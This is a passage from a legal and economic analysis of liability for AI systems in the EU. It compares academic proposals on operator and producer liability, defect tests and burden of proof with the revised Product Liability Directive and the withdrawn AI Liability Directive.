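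Buiten and colleagues draw on Gerhard Wagner to argue that liability should shift to the producer as control does. As machines become autonomous, fewer accidents depend on how careful the user is, so liability does more good if it falls on the firm that can change the design. Wagner argues that the operator's duty then shrinks to using the machine safely. Buiten and colleagues add that many systems still need supervision, so operators should keep some liability.

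In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues apply this to a clinician who uses software that suggests diagnoses or drugs. They cite evidence from 2018 that doctors regularly miss cancer but seldom see it where there is none, whereas AI tools seldom miss it but flag many healthy cells. Together they do better than either alone if the doctor weeds out the false alarms. That takes time, and if she dismisses a warning that turns out to be right, the patient can point out that she had been warned. She may have to justify every disagreement with the software, which gives her another reason not to use it.

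Buiten and colleagues suggest that a doctor may not be at fault if she relied on a certified, widely used tool and its error was not obvious. A court would ask whether she checked the result or followed it blindly. They also want the law to settle when failing to use a proven tool counts as fault. A high error rate could shift some liability to the producer, but not all of it, since the doctor makes the final decision. They leave open what she should owe if nobody would have tried to treat the patient without the tool.

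### When users trust the system too much

How carefully a doctor checks software's advice depends on how much she trusts it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses the accuracy of an advisory system and a user who decides how much thought to give a decision. If the user judges the accuracy correctly, she should bear all of the liability. She then gives the decision the right amount of thought, and the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy because she will pay more for a system that makes her less likely to owe damages.

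A user with automation bias overestimates the AI system's accuracy and thinks too little. Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can help indirectly. If the user's trust grows faster than the system's true accuracy, she overpays for improvements and the manufacturer makes the system more accurate than is worthwhile. A manufacturer that bears part of the liability invests less, so the user trusts the system less and thinks harder. But she also has less to lose from a mistake, which gives her less reason to think hard. If her trust grows more slowly than the true accuracy, the manufacturer invests too little, and sharing liability may reduce or worsen this problem. It is unclear how common the bias is. Obidzinski and Oytana cite one study in which radiologists made too little use of AI predictions and another that found no significant bias in either direction among child protection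 workers.

In that model, the user knows at least roughly how accurate the system is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that buyers know only the general state of the technology and cannot see what a particular developer has added. If operators bear the liability, they check the output exactly when checking is worthwhile, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because doing so would neither let it charge more nor save it any damages. If the developer bears the liability, it invests in accuracy, but operators may check too little and take too many risks.

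De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better only if it leads operators to check, and that developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a system either works from sound information or gives an answer that is right half the time. Operator liability does better when the technology is sound between about 14% and 65% of the time, and developer liability does better above that. So liability should move towards developers as AI improves. Buiten and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they base it on control, whereas De Chiara and colleagues base it on buyers being unable to see what they are buying.

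De Chiara and colleagues also study a rule similar to the proof-of-effort remedy. The developer pays if the operator can show that she checked the output; otherwise the operator pays. Under this rule, operators check too much, sometimes only to avoid liability. But if courts can verify the checking, plain operator liability does better in only a few cases.

### Autonomy labels

An operator's duty to supervise depends on what the producer led her to expect. If producers bear more liability for systems they sell as fully autonomous, they have a reason to market them as less than fully autonomous. Buiten and colleagues expect producers to write long manuals listing the situations in which the user must watch the machine. In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues note that iRobot advertised the Roomba as doing the vacuuming for its owners but did not call it autonomous. Tesla had buyers sign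 a contract agreeing to keep their hands on the wheel even with the autopilot on.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz propose "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels, that would show buyers how much supervision a system needs. Courts could use the labels to divide responsibility, and buyers are more likely to read a label than a long list of warnings. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that a producer might keep a human supervisor in the design only to get a label with less liability, even if a fully autonomous version would be safer. Someone other than the producer should therefore assign the label, after testing whether ordinary users can supervise the system as it requires.

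### Strict liability by sector or for all high-risk AI

Strict operator liability would compensate victims even when a properly supervised system did something nobody expected, and it would save the cost of arguing about what the operator should have noticed. Buiten and colleagues compare it with the liability that many member states already impose for animals and employees. The comparison with animals is weak, because that liability is usually justified by an abnormal danger, and they expect AI to make most activities safer. The comparison with employees is better, because an employer who delegates a task exposes others to risk and should bear the consequences, although the law usually presumes that employers control their staff.

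In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a general liability regime for AI, whereas Buiten and colleagues favour a sector-by-sector approach. Operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable, and an annex, reviewed at least every six months, would list every high-risk system. Operators of other AI would have to disprove fault to avoid liability. The term "operator" included both the "frontend operator", who runs a system and benefits from it, and the "backend operator", who defines its features and supplies data and support. The backend operator may well be the producer.

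Buiten and colleagues object that the same device can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another, so the annex would have to list uses as well as systems. Parties would go to court over whether a device is AI at all and whether it is high-risk. A system that keeps learning may also become riskier after legislators decide whether to list it. Legislators could instead add liability rules to the existing safety laws for cars and medical devices, and extend the rules for vehicles to drones, with compulsory insurance. Buiten and colleagues suspect that too few high-risk applications would then remain to justify a general regime that cuts across national law, though they grant that such a regime would adapt more easily to new technology.

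Buiten, de Streel and Peitz do not count the applications that would remain, and generative AI has made their guess harder to defend. De Chiara and colleagues name lawyers, doctors, engineers and programmers among its users, and not all of their fields have product safety laws to which a liability rule could be added. But this variety of users also makes high-risk uses harder to list, which supports the first objection to the Parliament's plan.

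A July 2025 study by Andrea Bertolini for the Parliament's legal affairs committee again recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. This resembles the remedy for substitute care, in which the law holds one party liable and leaves it to share the liability with the others by contract. The victim would not have to find out who was careless. But where safety needs care from both sides, the rule works only if the contracts give each side a suitable share of the liability.

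## Defects, proof and disclosure in EU law

A victim who sues the producer of an AI product has to show that the product was defective. A robot vacuum with a dead temperature sensor is clearly defective. The case is harder if the sensors worked, the software ran as intended and the vacuum still drove onto a hot floor heater.

### Counting failures across a fleet

Buiten and colleagues would judge such a product by the overall failure rate of all systems running the same algorithm. One wrong diagnosis would not make a diagnostic tool defective. If the tool gave wrong diagnoses more often than is acceptable, every copy would be defective, because every copy runs the same software.

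Buiten, de Streel and Peitz reject a simpler rule that would treat any harm caused by a fully autonomous system as a defect. There is a case for the rule, since the producer designs how the system learns and is best placed to judge whether it is safe enough to sell. They object that it demands absolute safety. Producers would pay for all of the harm while much of the benefit went to others, and owners would pay too little for the risks they impose by using the system. Citing a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, they add that waiting for nearly perfect AI probably does more harm than accepting some failures.

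Courts could instead compare the machine with a careful person in the same situation. Buiten and colleagues think this would mislead them, because people want AI to do better than humans. A driver also decides what to do at one moment on one road, whereas a programmer's choices affect every car in the series. Finally, machines and people make different mistakes. A self-driving car might miss a white truck against a bright sky that an attentive driver would notice. A court that considered only that mistake would fault the car even if it had far fewer accidents overall.

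The average human record is still useful for deciding whether to allow a product. In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues note that, on a pure cost-benefit view, society should use any self-driving car that is even slightly safer than a human driver. But its maker may still have taken too little care. Suppose a car causes four accidents where human drivers would cause five. The car is worth having, but if a cheap software change would have cut the four accidents to one, the maker should have made that change.

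Under the failure-rate test, the acceptable rate is p*, the risk that remains after efficient care. Courts must therefore know p* to decide whether a product is defective. Lawyers call product liability strict, but under this test it loses one advantage of strict liability, which is that courts do not need to know p*. Buiten and colleagues hope that safety standards will help, but they give no method for setting the rate.

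A large fleet reveals the actual failure rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, if a court accepts a 1% risk and 100 robots cause accidents in a year, the victims get nothing from the producer. If 500 do, all the robots are defective and presumably all 500 victims can claim, although about 100 of them would have been hurt even at the accepted rate. But the first victim has to sue before anyone knows the failure rate. The rate is also less informative if the software changes every month or each robot keeps learning in its owner's home. Buiten and colleagues consider requiring producers to "freeze" a system before selling it, but point out that society would then lose the benefits of further learning.

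Gerhard Wagner, whom Buiten, de Streel and Peitz cite in the 2021 report, fears that courts would end up finding every algorithm on the market defective except the safest. Under Article 7 of the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), however, a product is not defective solely because a better one is available. A claimant could still point to the better product as evidence that a lower failure rate was possible.

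### Comparing designs instead

Buiten, writing alone in 2024, instead preferred to judge design flaws by the risk-utility test, as American courts mostly do. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The court weighs the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness against the harm it would have prevented. She would keep strict liability for manufacturing flaws, which affect single items, because users can do little about them.

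This is a change from the working paper, in which Buiten and her co-authors decided against separate rules for manufacturing and design defects. They reasoned that most AI defects lie in the design, so separate rules would give victims of AI less protection than victims of other products.

The risk-utility test requires less information than the failure-rate test. With the figures used earlier, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% costs the firm €5,000 and prevents €10,000 of expected harm. A court that compares these two designs can find the riskier one defective without knowing that 1% is the best achievable balance. But the claimant must propose the safer design, and the producer usually holds the evidence for it. Buiten also accepts that some AI systems may have no reasonable alternative, in which case regulators would have to decide whether to allow the system.

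She was disappointed that the Commission's 2022 proposal for a new product directive kept the old test of whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. The public may trust AI too much or too little, and low expectations of a new technology would give its makers a standard that is easy to meet. The proposal did not settle whether courts could weigh risk against utility. She welcomed its longer list of circumstances for courts to consider, but found some of them ambiguous. A system's ability to learn, for example, could be a reason to extend the producer's liability or to limit it.

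The adopted text keeps the expectation test and adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. This is consistent with Buiten's view that regulators can do much of the weighing in advance, when they set safety standards.

### Victims who never claim

Even a perfect definition of a defect does little to improve safety if victims do not sue. In the 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues suppose that an accident causes each victim 100 in harm and that only 60% seek compensation. Some do not realise that they have a claim, and others find going to court too expensive. The injurer then expects to pay 60 for each 100 of harm and takes too little care. To restore the incentive to take enough care, a court would have to award each claimant 100/0.6, or about 167.

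The same thing happens when victims sue but cannot prove their case. If only half of the claimants succeed, the injurer pays for 30% of the harm, and damages would have to be about 333. AI makes failure of proof more likely because the producer has the design documents, test results and logs, while the victim may see only that a machine behaved oddly. With the cost of care assumed earlier and a harm of €1 million, a strictly liable firm that expects to pay for 60% of the harm reduces the risk to about 1.3%, rather than the 1% it would choose if it expected to pay for all of it.

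Higher damages would correct the incentive, but they would overpay some victims and leave the rest with nothing. They are also unavailable under the revised directive, which compensates for actual losses. The alternative is to help more victims win by making proof easier. If this raised the share of harm that the firm pays for to 90%, the risk would fall to about 1.05%. But if proof becomes so easy that people also win when something else caused their injuries, the firm pays for harm it could not have prevented.

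### A lower standard or a reversed burden

The law can make proof easier by lowering the standard of proof, which is how sure a court has to be, or by shifting the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the court is unsure. Suppose the evidence leaves a judge 60% confident that a robot was defective. A victim who bears the burden of proof loses if the law requires near certainty, but wins if it requires only that a defect be more likely than not. If the judge is only 40% confident, she loses under either standard. She would win only if the producer had to prove with near certainty that the robot was sound.

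Buiten and colleagues prefer the lower standard of proof to a general reversal of the burden, which would shift much of the risk to producers and upset the balance of the 1985 directive. They also expect AI products to record what they do, so victims may have better evidence than after an accident with an ordinary machine. They would combine the lower standard with duties to disclose evidence, rules that shift the cost of experts, and requirements to keep logs where data protection law allows. Some national courts already order disclosure or reallocate experts' fees.

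The 2021 report makes an exception for healthcare. A patient may be unable to prove anything against the doctor, the hospital or the producer, and explanations of the algorithm are unlikely to solve the problem. Buiten and colleagues therefore call it "prudent" to reverse the burden of proving fault, causation or both. The working paper omits the healthcare chapter, including this exception. The argument from opacity would apply just as well to many other AI systems, so it is not obvious why the exception should be limited to healthcare.

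Buiten and colleagues observe that victims suing operators might even prefer a presumption to strict liability, because a presumption can cover causation as well as fault.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed what became the revised Product Liability Directive, together with the *AI Liability Directive* (2022). The second proposal would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, for any kind of victim and any kind of damage that national law recognises. In the Commission's consultation, consumer groups, academic institutions and members of the public strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered it disproportionate. The Commission chose to address the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability later. Like Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, it declined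 to reverse the burden of proof, for fear of discouraging innovation.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software, classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, misses a tumour, and the patient suspects that the developer trained it on poor data.

Under Article 3, she could ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence about the system. She would first have to show enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to protect trade secrets. She could also seek evidence from a provider or user she was not suing, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. If the developer was the defendant and refused to comply, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, though the developer could try to disprove this.

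Article 4 dealt with causation, which in such a case has two links. Poor training data led the software to miss the tumour, and the missed tumour led to the patient's injury. She would have to prove the second link herself. Once she established the developer's fault, with or without the help of Article 3, the court could presume the first link if it was likely in the circumstances. The developer could rebut this presumption too. The presumption would have helped her with the harder link to prove, because the software's opacity makes it difficult to trace the missed tumour to the training data.

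The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, objected that only claimants had a right to disclosure. One justification for this imbalance is that the developer usually holds most of the evidence. But a defendant may also need evidence that only the claimant has, such as a damaged device or a record of how she used it.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker criticised both 2022 proposals as half-hearted and considered the contrast between a fault-based directive and a strict one fictional. He is partly right about the contrast, because the test for a design defect is close to the test for fault, and a presumption of fault that a defendant cannot rebut in practice works much like strict liability. But the contrast still holds for manufacturing flaws such as the vacuum's dead sensor. The Commission could reply to the charge of half-heartedness that it had planned a second stage, in which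 it would reconsider strict liability once it had evidence from the first.

Neither stage happened. The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it foresaw no agreement on the text, and published the withdrawal on 6 October 2025. It said it would consider whether to make a new proposal or take another approach.

The withdrawal leaves claims against operators to national law, including the neighbour's claim against the owner of the vacuum. Many claims against producers are also left to national law, because the revised Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals. It covers only death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A factory whose robot wrecks other machines has to rely on national law or its contracts, as does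 an investor who loses money by following advice from software. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects can use discrimination law, but without the help with proof that the withdrawn directive would have given her.

### What the revised directive changes

The revised directive defines software as a product. Buiten and colleagues had argued for this, reasoning that an error in an insulin app is equally dangerous whether the patient downloads the app or installs it from a disc. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity remains exempt. The directive also treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. This partly addresses the authors' worry that the line between products and services is fading.

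Under the 1985 rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. The EU's new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. Courts must also take into account how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. Buiten and colleagues had wanted clear criteria for how long producers must provide updates. The directive sets no fixed period, although claims generally expire after ten years. They had also wanted a user's failure to install an update to count against liability. Under the directive, this failure can reduce the compensation of an owner who ignored the update, but not that of a neighbour who was also harmed.

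Article 9 requires producers to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made her claim plausible. Defendants can also demand evidence from claimants, which largely answers the Centre for European Policy's objection. However, the court presumes a defect if the producer fails to disclose, while the directive attaches no such presumption to a claimant's refusal.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but gives her several presumptions that the producer can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the producer withholds evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. A robot vacuum that bursts into flames on a bare floor would count as an obvious malfunction, but one that drives onto a heater while otherwise running normally might not. A wrong diagnosis probably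 would not either, since nothing visibly breaks. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

The directive also has a more general presumption for cases that none of these fits. If technical complexity or another obstacle makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or the causal link, once the claimant shows that it is likely. This is close to the lower standard that Buiten and colleagues recommended, but the claimant must first persuade the court that her difficulties are excessive, so how much she gains will depend on how readily courts accept that.

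The revised directive keeps the development-risk defence, which covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed. Buiten and colleagues feared that makers of learning systems would use this defence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would learn. The defence now depends on knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a manufacturer that can still send updates cannot rely only on what people knew at the time of sale. Courts must still decide whether a defect is undiscoverable when engineers know that a system will sometimes fail but cannot predict how.

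The table compares the authors' recommendations with the outcome.

| Recommendation | Outcome | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Treat software as a product | Adopted | Covers all software except non-commercial open-source software |
| Cover updates and learning after sale | Adopted | Liability continues while the manufacturer has control |
| Define defects by an acceptable failure rate | Not adopted | Courts apply the safety that people may expect or the law requires |
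| Lower the standard of proof | Partly adopted | Likelihood is enough if proof is excessively difficult |
| Require disclosure of evidence | Adopted | Applies to both sides |
| Shift the cost of experts | Not adopted | Left to national law |
| Require logs | Partly adopted | The AI Act requires records for high-risk systems |
| Reverse the burden for healthcare AI | Not adopted | The general presumptions apply |
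| Clarify the development-risk defence | Partly adopted | Extended to the period of the manufacturer's control |
| Ease proof against operators | Not adopted | The Commission withdrew its proposal |
| Introduce autonomy labels | Not adopted | Courts consider whatever labelling a product has |

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself bind private firms, so if a country is late, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the new rules as far as the wording of that law allows. The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, but a correction in May 2026 changed this to after 8 December. A robot vacuum that reached the market in November 2026 will generally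 stay under the 1985 rules, even if a faulty update makes it dangerous two years later.
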